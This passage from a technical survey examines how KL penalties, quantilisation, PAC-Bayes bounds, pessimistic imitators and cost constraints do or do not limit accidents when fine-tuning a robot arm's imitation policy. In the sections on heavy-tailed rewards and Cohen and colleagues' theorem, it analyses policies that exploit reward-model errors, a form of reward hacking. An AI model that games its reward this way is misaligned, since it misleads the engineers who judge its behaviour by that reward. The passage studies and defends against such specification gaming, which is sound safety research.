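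Only the robot's design can make an action impossible. Tuning cannot make a motor turn faster than its maximum speed, and *DriveDPO* can never choose a path outside its fixed list of candidates. These limits hold at any divergence, so they don't depend on the KL term.

### What a penalty charges for a hazard

So far $D$ has been a hard limit, but most of the methods described earlier use a penalty. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty and could not find a setting that worked. Once their model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer had a visible effect, and a penalty strong enough to stop that strategy kept the model from learning anything. They therefore switched to the fixed budget.

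The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence. Strong enough evidence outweighs any nonzero prior, so a high enough reward can make an action likely even if the reference policy rarely takes it and the reward is wrong.

Suppose the reward model scores all of the cup arm's ordinary runs equally but mistakenly scores accident runs higher, perhaps because they are fast and nobody labelled any of them. The table shows the best policy's accident probability for different sizes of this error, given a starting probability of one in a million.

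| Error in the accident's favour | Accident probability | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| $5\beta$ | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| $10\beta$ | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| $15\beta$ | 77% | 10 nats |

A reward error of $10\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\beta = 0.05$ that is an error of 0.5, a third of the difference in reward between the detour and the path over the papers. The resulting policy is 0.19 nats from the reference, less than the divergence from changing a 90/10 choice of routes to 50/50, so measuring the divergence would not reveal the error.

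By the same formula, tuning can also make the accident less likely. If the reward model correctly scores the accident $10\beta$ lower than an ordinary run, the best policy causes it about once in 22 billion runs. The reward therefore determines whether tuning makes this accident more or less likely, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy responds to the reward.

A reward with a fixed range is safer. If it always lies between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a behaviour at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before tuning. That limit is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Rewards for completing a task usually have a fixed range, and so does *DriveDPO*'s simulator score. But this limit applies to the exact best policy, which real training only approximates.

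### When the reward has no upper limit

Kwa and colleagues show that a limit on KL divergence can fail completely to control reward errors if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$. They prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

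Their proof constructs a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. Runs with rewards above $t$ then contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. As $t$ increases, the policy needs fewer of these runs, and if the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the KL divergence required shrinks towards zero.

Two example rewards show the effect of the tail. Under the reference policy, one has a heavy tail, exceeding $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, and the other has a light tail, exceeding $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. The table gives the KL divergence that results from following the recipe with $c = 10$.

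| Threshold | Share of runs above it after tuning | Cost with heavy tail | Cost with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, raising the average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats, whatever method is used. With the heavy tail, the penalty does not deter such an increase at any value of $\beta$.

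In the last row, the tuned policy behaves as before in 99.999% of runs and exploits an enormous reward error in the others. Its real usefulness may be unchanged. The accident inequality still holds, and a divergence of 0.0003 nats keeps the chance of a one-in-a-million accident below 0.01%. But the engineers can no longer treat a higher reward as evidence of a better policy, because a few runs in which the arm does something bizarre can produce both a sharp rise in reward and a tiny divergence.

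To see how likely this is in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random words, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random words were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. Giving the best result in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is far from the large gain for little divergence that the theorem describes.

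Those models score text, and a reward model for robot movements could have different tails. The version of the theorem for policies also assumes that each action has a fully predictable result and that the reward depends only on the final state. These assumptions suit generating text better than handling objects, where a cup can slip unpredictably.

Light-tailed reward errors don't remove the problem either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty improves real outcomes if such errors are also independent of true quality, but they note that real errors seem to violate this condition.

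### Measures that react more strongly to rare events

Later work replaces KL with divergences that charge more for making rare events common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1} \ln \sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where a higher order $\alpha$ gives large probability ratios more weight. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio anywhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In their language-model experiments, higher orders also reduced the inflation of the reward and kept it closer to a more trusted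 one.

The choice of order matters just as much for accidents. Starting from one accident per million runs, the same limit allows very different numbers:

| Limit on the whole run | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 per million | 101 per million | 1.01 per million |
| 0.1 | 12,000 per million | 325 per million | 1.1 per million |
| 1 | 95,000 per million | 1,300 per million | 2.7 per million |

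Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a different argument to arrive at the chi-squared divergence, a close relative of the order-2 measure. They compare how often each policy visits each situation, because a penalty on action probabilities can miss that slightly different actions lead to very different places. In one of their tests, self-driving cars in simulated traffic earned reward for average speed, although the real aim was shorter journeys for everyone. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys in normal driving, but may not under heavy optimisation.

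"Correlated Proxies" proves a lower limit on how much the real objective improves. The limit depends on how well the reward correlates with that objective under the reference policy. Penalising changes in the situations visited gave better real outcomes than penalising changes in actions in every environment tested, including one for blood glucose control. However, the proof concerns average performance, which can be good even if the controller occasionally causes a disaster. Engineers also have to estimate the divergence with a second neural network, so they cannot enforce a limit on it exactly.

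### Capping the probability ratio

The last column of the table corresponds to a simple rule. If tuning may not make any run more than $c$ times as likely as it was, then

$$p \le c\,p_0$$

because every accident run obeys the same cap. With $c = 10$, a one-in-a-million accident stays below one in 100,000, whatever the reward model gets wrong.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, a method with this property. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to agents that maximise a goal and ignore whatever the goal leaves out, such as one that causes a crash while making money on the stock market. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's behaviours by reward and picks at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to how often the reference policy chooses them. With $q = 0.1$ it picks from the best 10%, so no behaviour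 becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

Such a policy is 2.3 nats from the reference. A KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow the same accident in 20% of runs, because it also permits policies that concentrate their change from the reference on making the accident more likely.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the demonstrated behaviour has an average hidden cost of $k$, meaning a cost the reward leaves out, the quantiliser's average hidden cost is at most $k/q$. This guarantee requires that the reward leave out only costs, not benefits that could offset them, as is the case with accidents. The quantiliser also gets the most reward of any policy with the same cap on the ratio. A method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity has no such guarantee when actions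 are continuous, because any single action has zero probability in the demonstrations.

The cap has to cover the whole run, because the factors allowed at each decision multiply. A cap of 1.1 at each of 100 decisions allows a total factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, which is enough to raise the chance of an accident from one in a million to 1.4%. The cap at each decision would have to be about 1.023 to keep the total factor at 10.

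Carey tested quantilisation with human demonstrations on three simulated control tasks, each with a misleading reward. One task rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. On all three tasks, the quantilisers did better on the real aim than agents trained only on the reward. The quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, where the best version used the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations. On a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on the top demonstrations, so they only approximated the capped policy and did not enforce the cap exactly.

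An exact cap is easy to build for a robot that plans its whole movement at once. The robot can draw ten plans from the frozen reference policy and carry out the one with the highest reward. The probability of an accident is then at most ten times the original, because each of the ten plans has the original chance of causing an accident.

A limit on divergence can also reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited optimisation of this kind sacrifices too much performance for the safety it gives general AI systems, because it restricts everything the system does, safe or unsafe. For the cup arm, the loss depends on the preference. The reference policy already takes the detour around the papers in 20% of runs, so a cap of 5 is enough to let the arm take it every time. If the reference took the detour once in a million runs, the cap would have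 to be a million, which is too loose to protect anyone. The same problem can arise when the desired change would improve safety, since a safer policy can be far from the reference.

### When a KL term does buy a guarantee

One line of robotics research has proved a limit on the rate of failure that contains a KL divergence. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) examines how a robot trained in a limited number of environments would perform in new ones. The method trains a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws one policy at random before each run and keeps it throughout.

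Call the distribution before training $P_0$ and the one after training $P$. The robot's cost in each environment lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training environments,

$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in the training environments and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost in new ones.

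With 1,000 training environments, a divergence of 10 nats and $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm is 8.75 and the square root is $\sqrt{18.75/2000} \approx 0.097$. If the robot collided in 5% of training runs, its expected collision rate in new environments is at most 14.7%.

Ten nats is tolerable here, although under the earlier inequality it would let the probability of an accident rise from one in a million to 76%. The two divergences measure different things. The KL in this formula compares distributions over policies, so it is counted once, however many decisions a run contains. It accounts for how closely training has fitted the choice of policy to the particular environments used, and the formula holds even if $P_0$ gives dangerous policies high probability. The evidence of safety comes from the measured cost, and the KL term limits how misleading that measurement can be.

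Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to a simulated vehicle that drove at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. With 1,000 training environments, a slightly tighter version of the formula guaranteed a collision rate of at most 12.1%, and the actual rate was about 8.8%. With 10,000 environments, the guaranteed limit was 9.6% and the actual rate was 8.3%. They also flew a small drone through obstacles. Its guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

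In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) brought the method closer to preference tuning by learning $P_0$ from demonstrations. They trained a network whose behaviour depends on a small set of random numbers, froze it, and tuned only the distribution of those numbers. Tuning minimised the guaranteed cost, so the KL term acted as a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The reward came from the task, not from human preferences.

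| Task | Imitation only | Guaranteed after tuning | Measured in simulation | Measured on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes (easy) | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
| Crossing a furnished room | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% | not tested |

The room task is the closest to a test of physical safety, because a run counted as a success only if the robot touched neither furniture nor walls. On box pushing, two of the three real-arm results fell below the guarantee. Each came from only 15 trials, so chance could explain the shortfalls, but Ren, Veer and Majumdar suspect poor depth images and differences between the simulated and real physics. The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, which isn't true when training takes place in a simulator and testing on a real table.

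Majumdar and colleagues can relax that assumption if engineers can state how far the new distribution is from the old one. When the obstacle task used larger cylinders than in training, the guaranteed success rate with 5,000 environments was 80.3%, and the actual rate was about 92%. Nobody knows that distance for a person at a table. If no hands appeared in the training environments, the average cost contains no information about hands.

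This method also can't practically guarantee very low accident rates. With 1,000 training environments, a divergence of 10 nats and no collisions in training, the tighter version of the formula still gives a limit of 1.9%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million at the same divergence would take about 24 million collision-free environments.

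## How reliable is an imitation policy as the reference?

The limit on accidents in the last section starts from the reference policy's own accident rate. That policy is a learned copy of the demonstrators, and it can do things they never did. A tuned policy can have a small KL divergence from the copy and a large one from the demonstrators, even when the demonstrators' divergence from the copy is small, as Cohen and colleagues show with a two-outcome example. Suppose the demonstrators never swing the cup arm over the person's lap, but the copy does so in 0.5% of runs. The divergence of the demonstrators from the copy, which imitation training reduces, is only $-\ln 0.995 \approx 0.005$ nats. A tuned policy identical to the copy is 0 nats from it, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because it sometimes swings the arm over the lap and they never do.

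### From 1 millimetre to 14 centimetres

A copy can match the demonstrators almost perfectly on every recorded observation and still end up far from them. Let $x_t$ be the cup arm's sideways distance from the demonstrated path at step $t$, and let $u_t$ be the correction the policy commands. Suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

An uncorrected error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 centimetres after 52 steps ($1.1^{52} \approx 142$), which is 5.2 seconds at ten commands a second.

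A demonstrator would have steered back, but skilled demonstrators rarely leave the path, so their recordings contain little information about how to return to it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a system like this one in which the sign of the 1.1 is unknown. If $x$ is always zero in the recordings, they fit both signs equally well. A policy that commands $u = kx$ multiplies the error by $|1.1 + k|$ at each step if the sign is positive and by $|-1.1 + k|$ if it is negative. With $k = -1.1$, the error vanishes after one step in the first case but grows 2.2-fold at every step in the second. No choice of $k$ brings both factors below 1.1.

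Their main theorem covers a seemingly easier case, in which errors would fade if the robot made no corrections. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that a copy can achieve on the demonstrator's own observations. For some tasks of $H$ steps, the copy's error in operation is at least proportional to $1.05^H \varepsilon$, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. At that rate, an error of 1 millimetre grows to 14 centimetres in about 102 steps.

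No training method that uses only the recordings can prevent this growth in policies that respond smoothly, use only the current state and add the same kind of noise everywhere, such as a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread. If the robot is unstable without feedback, like a humanoid that falls over when its motors stop correcting, the error can double at every step, and no type of policy avoids this. The proof uses specially constructed worst cases, so it doesn't show that every arm drifts, but it does mean that accurate imitation on recorded data doesn't guarantee accurate behaviour in operation.

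The usual accuracy check, error on held-out demonstrations, can also be misleading. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a policy on the system from their proof, this error fell during training while the policy's error in operation rose.

A divergence penalty does not correct this drift. It compares the tuned policy with the reference at the observations the robot encounters, so a tuned policy that drifts exactly as the reference does gets no penalty.

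### Longer chunks and noisier demonstrations

A policy that can change which sign it assumes avoids the problem in the one-dimensional example. It first commands $-1.1x$ and then $+1.1x$. If the sign is positive, the error vanishes after the first command. If it is negative, an error of 1 millimetre grows to 2.2 millimetres after the first command and vanishes after the second.

Guessing at random at each step also usually works, and a diffusion policy can represent this kind of randomness. After ten steps the error is zero in all but one run in 1,024, where the equation gives an error of 2.7 metres. The average error may look good, but a safety constraint also has to hold in that run.

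Simchowitz and colleagues found that, on their synthetic system, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and that executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks help. If errors fade without feedback, executing long enough chunks keeps the error in operation within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. Predicting eight actions and executing only the first doesn't give this protection. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success.

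The condition that errors fade holds for many robot arms, because the policy commands gripper positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. It did not hold for a simulated running robot without such a controller, and chunking failed badly there. As described earlier, chunking also prevents the cup arm from responding to a hand until it plans again.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. While the demonstrator controls the robot, software adds a random disturbance to each command before the robot executes it, but records the command the demonstrator intended. The data then include small errors and the right response to each. The researchers prove that when a policy is trained on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs, its error in operation grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. On the running robot, this worked about as well as methods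 that repeatedly return to the demonstrator for new corrections. Recording the disturbed commands as if the demonstrator had intended them ruined the policy.

The demonstrators in these tests were trained policies, not people. Zhang and colleagues also caution that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. An engineer would presumably want to add noise to the cup arm's movements only while the cups are empty.

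### Most certain where it has no data

The demonstrations don't cover some situations, such as another person's hand on the table if everyone recorded alone. A good reference would be uncertain there. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied a common type of policy, a neural network that predicts both the mean and the spread of a Gaussian over actions. They found that the predicted spread was fairly small on the demonstrated paths and collapsed to almost zero away from them. Training only fits the network to the recordings, so nothing keeps the spread wide elsewhere.

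The collapse has a large effect on the penalty. For Gaussians with means $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$, where the subscript marks the reference, the reverse KL is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose tuning teaches the cup arm to stay 2 centimetres further from a hand, and the tuned policy's standard deviation is 2 centimetres. If the reference has the same spread, the KL divergence between them is 0.5 nats. If the reference's spread has collapsed to 1 millimetre, the divergence is about 397 nats, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the average reward would have to rise by nearly 200 to offset the penalty. The penalty is then strictest where the imitation policy has the least evidence for how it moves.

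The gradient of the penalty with respect to the mean is $(\mu - \mu_0)/\sigma_0^2$, which grows 400-fold in this example and can destabilise training. To test this, Rudner and colleagues compared several references with the same mean action, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and varied only the spread. As the spread shrank, the penalty and gradients exploded, and performance stalled or collapsed.

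Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with every recorded one. With a single recorded situation at distance $d$, the type they used for walking and running robots predicts a variance of

$$v\left(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance far from any data and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. The variance is zero at the recorded situation, 63% of $v$ at distance $\ell$, and almost all of $v$ at $3\ell$.

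In a simulation of a robot hand opening a door, the references compared had identical mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Tuning with the Gaussian process's spread raised success to nearly 100%. With spreads from neural networks, including groups of networks that vote, success never exceeded 20%. The neural-network references all had a minimum spread, but this did not solve the problem. The Gaussian process took up to four times as long per round of training, and the robot's inputs were positions and velocities, not camera images.

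This remedy improves learning but does not protect the person. With a wide spread, the penalty almost disappears in unfamiliar situations, so the reward alone determines what the arm does near the person's hand. That is an improvement only if the reward accounts for the hand.

Later work has tried to get similar behaviour from neural networks. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) tested networks whose action distributions return to a broad default spread away from the data. Adding them to two existing methods, along with imitation pre-training and a KL penalty, improved performance but did not make training fully stable. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) rewards an action more the more probable it is under the copy than under a uniform distribution. This encourages the robot to stay in familiar situations and return to them. It relies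 on the copy being uncertain elsewhere, because an action to which the copy gave high probability in an unfamiliar situation would also get a high reward.

### Do diffusion policies do the same?

The penalty can explode in the way Rudner and colleagues describe only if the network predicts its own spread. A diffusion policy takes its spread at each denoising step from the noise schedule, so its penalty cannot explode in the same way, but its distribution over finished movements can still be far too narrow.

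He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each cup position. They then moved the cup between those positions, moved it out of the camera's view, and placed distracting objects in the scene. In each case the policy reproduced one of its training movements almost exactly, rather than blending several, and it did the same when shown a picture of a cat or a dog. With distracting objects present, it defaulted to one or two movements.

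If the cup arm's policy behaved like this, a hand in the image might trigger a recorded movement, and a penalty would pull the tuned policy towards that movement. But the experiment did not include hands, and 30 demonstrations is a small dataset. He and colleagues expect that policies could start to generalise with much more data, so a vision-language-action model with thousands of hours of training may behave differently.

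### When the copy keeps too many possibilities open

Cohen and colleagues analyse a more cautious learner, which has a different problem. This ideal imitator considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. It initially favours simpler programs, halving the weight for each additional bit of length, and then updates the weights using the recordings.

One such program describes a person who behaves normally until a gloved hand appears, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If no recording contains a gloved hand, this program fits the data exactly as well as one that describes normal behaviour throughout. Suppose its description is $\Delta$ bits longer. Programs of this kind then keep at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the imitator gives the strange behaviour at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that those programs give it. A tuned policy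 that adopts the behaviour is therefore at most

$$\Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}$$

from the imitator. For $\Delta = 30$, that is 21 nats, more than enough to turn a one-in-a-million accident into a certainty under the earlier bound.

According to the theorem, such a policy exists for any event that has never happened before, and it can earn close to the highest reward the imitator's predictions allow. $\Delta$ depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the reward, not on how long the robot operates afterwards. More demonstrations don't help much. They make simple first-time events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

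Their experiment with the silent teacher, described in the last section, tests part of this argument. The reference was Mixtral, an open language model. A policy that always shows a behaviour found in one of the reference's conversations in 22,000 is 10 nats from the reference. The researchers doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps replying with silence, so the teacher with the 10-nat limit was probably more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. A second language model judged the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and in 89% with the 20-nat version. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can adopt simple, unhuman behaviour while staying close to an imitation policy, but it does not test the theorem's further claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple.

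The argument fits robots well in some respects, since people keep creating situations that no demonstration contains and nobody can restart the world after a spill. It fits poorly in others. No real robot policy weighs every possible program, and the diffusion policy that He and colleagues tested had the opposite fault of being too certain. The theorem also describes what a tuned policy could do, but tuning on a few hundred labels may never find such a strategy. The language-model result is probably most relevant to vision-language-action models, which are built from similar networks.

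### An imitator that asks for help

As a safer reference, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps only the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. With two plausible models of the people who trained the cup arm, the result could look like this:

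| Choice | First model | Second model | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route far from the person | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Route near the person | 10% | 29% | 10% |
| Route over the lap | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A limit on a tuned policy's divergence from the imitator then also limits its divergence from the demonstrators, which is never larger. The accident bound can therefore use the demonstrators' accident rate instead of the imitator's. Any tuned policy within the limit gives zero probability to an action that no demonstrator would take.

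People have to spend time answering the imitator's requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a toy simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered about half a million models and, averaged over 20 runs, asked for help around 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the time. No client left. At the same rate, a cup arm that executes 25 chunks for each of 1,000 cups a day would ask for help about 370 times a day, although the imitator asks less often as it learns.

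The proof guarantees that requests become rarer, but not how quickly. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. With the toy example's settings and equal starting weights for all the models, that limit is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which the researchers acknowledge is often unrealistic.

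In the theory, the demonstrator can choose the next action immediately, but a robot arm carrying tea at 1 metre per second has to stop safely before anyone can respond. Engineers also cannot compute the imitator exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model might miss the same possibility.

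Pessimism can also go into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model for language to give cautious scores. A policy tuned with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but a policy tuned with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. A cautious reward would help in the earlier example of the path over the person's lap, which the reward model overrated because nobody had compared it with anything. It would not change the imitation policy, but it would make the result depend less on that policy.

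### More data, corrections and alarms

These gaps may shrink as the copy improves. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, in some simplified settings, the KL divergence between the copy and the expert over a whole run falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many would reduce it about tenfold.

Simchowitz and colleagues explain that guarantees of this sort do not transfer directly to continuous movements, because the guarantees require the policy to reproduce the expert's actions exactly with high probability. A policy can learn to place the gripper within a tenth of a millimetre of where the expert would put it and still never match the position exactly. The variety of the recordings matters as well as their number. The researchers prove that if the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids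 exponential growth in error, even when the robot is unstable without feedback. Ten thousand nearly identical runs with nobody at the table would not meet that condition, and they would include no examples of the robot working near a person's hands.

Corrections collected during operation provide data from the situations the imitation policy reaches. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes collecting such corrections from fitting existing demonstrations more closely, because low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot's own mistakes determine what it sees. In older theory for tasks with discrete choices, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the run's length without such corrections, but only in proportion to the length with them, provided that the robot can recover from mistakes.

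A person could take over whenever the cup arm drifts towards a hand, and engineers could add those corrections to the training data. They would need to retrain the reference as well as the tuned policy, or the penalty would pull the arm back towards the uncorrected movement. The arm would still drift towards a hand the first time, before anyone could correct it.

Detectors are meant to recognise problems as they begin. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses two networks to recognise unfamiliar observations. One has random, frozen weights, and the other is trained to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs, so their outputs diverge when an observation is unfamiliar. Because robots can often cope with brief or mild surprises, the detector bases each alarm on several recent observations. It needs only a few successful runs for training and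 calibration, and no examples of failure.

*ActProbe* (2026) uses the action chunks instead of the images. It measures how much each new chunk disagrees with the previous one and how large the commanded movements are. Across several policies and benchmarks, it raised alarms before the failure was visible. On unseen tasks, it outscored the other detectors compared by 9.0% on a standard measure of how well early signals separate failed runs from successful ones.

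The findings of He and colleagues suggest a weakness in this approach. A policy that responds to an unfamiliar image with a smooth recorded movement may produce chunks that look normal, so engineers would need to monitor the images too. He and colleagues built such a check into a simpler policy. The check flags the current image if it is too far from every training image.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes many other detectors, including vision-language models that score the robot's progress. Most look for unfamiliar situations or signs of approaching task failure, and neither is the same as danger. A new tablecloth is unfamiliar but harmless, and an arm can deliver every cup while passing too close to a hand. If the demonstrations included hands, an image of a hand would count as familiar, and a detector of unfamiliar images could fail to raise an alarm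 even as the gripper moved towards the hand.

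## What do explicit safety constraints during training add?

An imitation policy can have hazardous behaviours that its demonstrators never showed, and a divergence penalty helps preserve them along with the useful skills. Constrained training limits hazardous behaviour directly. Engineers choose a measure of the hazard, such as the number of time steps in which the cup arm's gripper moves within 20 centimetres of a hand. They then train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average of that measure under a set limit.

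### Maximising reward under a cost limit

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward. A CMDP adds a cost $c_t$ at each step and a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

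Here $J_R$ is the expected reward, summed in the same way. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

The usual way to train a large network under such a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost. Engineers train the policy for a while on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, then measure the average cost in new runs. They update the price by

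$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

and train again. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast it moves.

Suppose the cup arm's fastest path breaks the 20-centimetre rule in four time steps per run on average, and the engineers set a limit of one. Each centimetre of detour away from the person removes one of the four, but a detour of $y$ centimetres lowers the reward by $0.05y^2$. At a price of $\lambda$, the best detour is then $10\lambda$ centimetres, up to a maximum of four. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a starting price of zero, the first three rounds look like this:

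| Round | Price | Detour | Average cost | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 cm | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 cm | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 2.25 cm | 1.75 | 0.2625 |

The excess over the limit halves each round, and the penalty multiplier approaches 0.3. At that value, the arm makes a three-centimetre detour and the cost is exactly one. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the multiplier would jump to 0.45 after the first round, and the arm would take a longer detour than the limit requires until the multiplier fell.

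### Charging for harm or for unfamiliarity

The weight $\beta$ on a divergence penalty also sets the strength of a penalty during training, but engineers usually fix it in advance, and it applies to any difference from the reference policy, harmful or not. A cost constraint penalises only movement that causes violations. It therefore allows an unfamiliar route that keeps clear of everyone, but penalises a dangerous habit in full, however common that habit is in the reference policy.

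Take the earlier example in which the reference policy knocks a neighbouring cup in 15% of runs and the task reward is the same either way. A KL penalty alone leaves the habit at 15%. Now suppose the engineers keep the penalty, add a cost of one for each run with a knock, and set the limit at 0.01. The best policy for the combined objective multiplies the odds of a knock by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Getting from 15% to 1% means cutting the odds by a factor of about 17.5, so the price settles at

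$$\lambda = \beta \ln 17.5 \approx 1.4$$

for $\beta = 0.5$, and at about 14 for $\beta = 5$. The loop finds either value by itself. A stronger divergence penalty therefore slows the correction but does not prevent it, provided that the reference policy sometimes avoids the knock. The DPO on safety labels described earlier also trains on information about harm, but it has no step that checks the new policy against a limit.

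### Five hazards in simulated homes

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA model that controls a mobile robot with an arm. The robot had to find an object in a house, pick one up from a surface, or do both in sequence. Training started from SPOC, an imitation policy.

The policy learns nothing from a penalty on safety violations unless it commits some during training. The researchers therefore drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 object models, and made sure the scenes included five kinds of hazard. Each violation counts as one unit when the penalty is calculated.

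| Hazard | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a confined space |
| Blind spot | It hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see |
| Fragile collection | It disturbs objects that stand close together |
| Critical point | It dislodges an unstable object, such as a knife on a table edge |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches something like a hot stove |

To find the unstable objects, the software gives everything in the scene a tiny push, notes what moves, and restores the scene.

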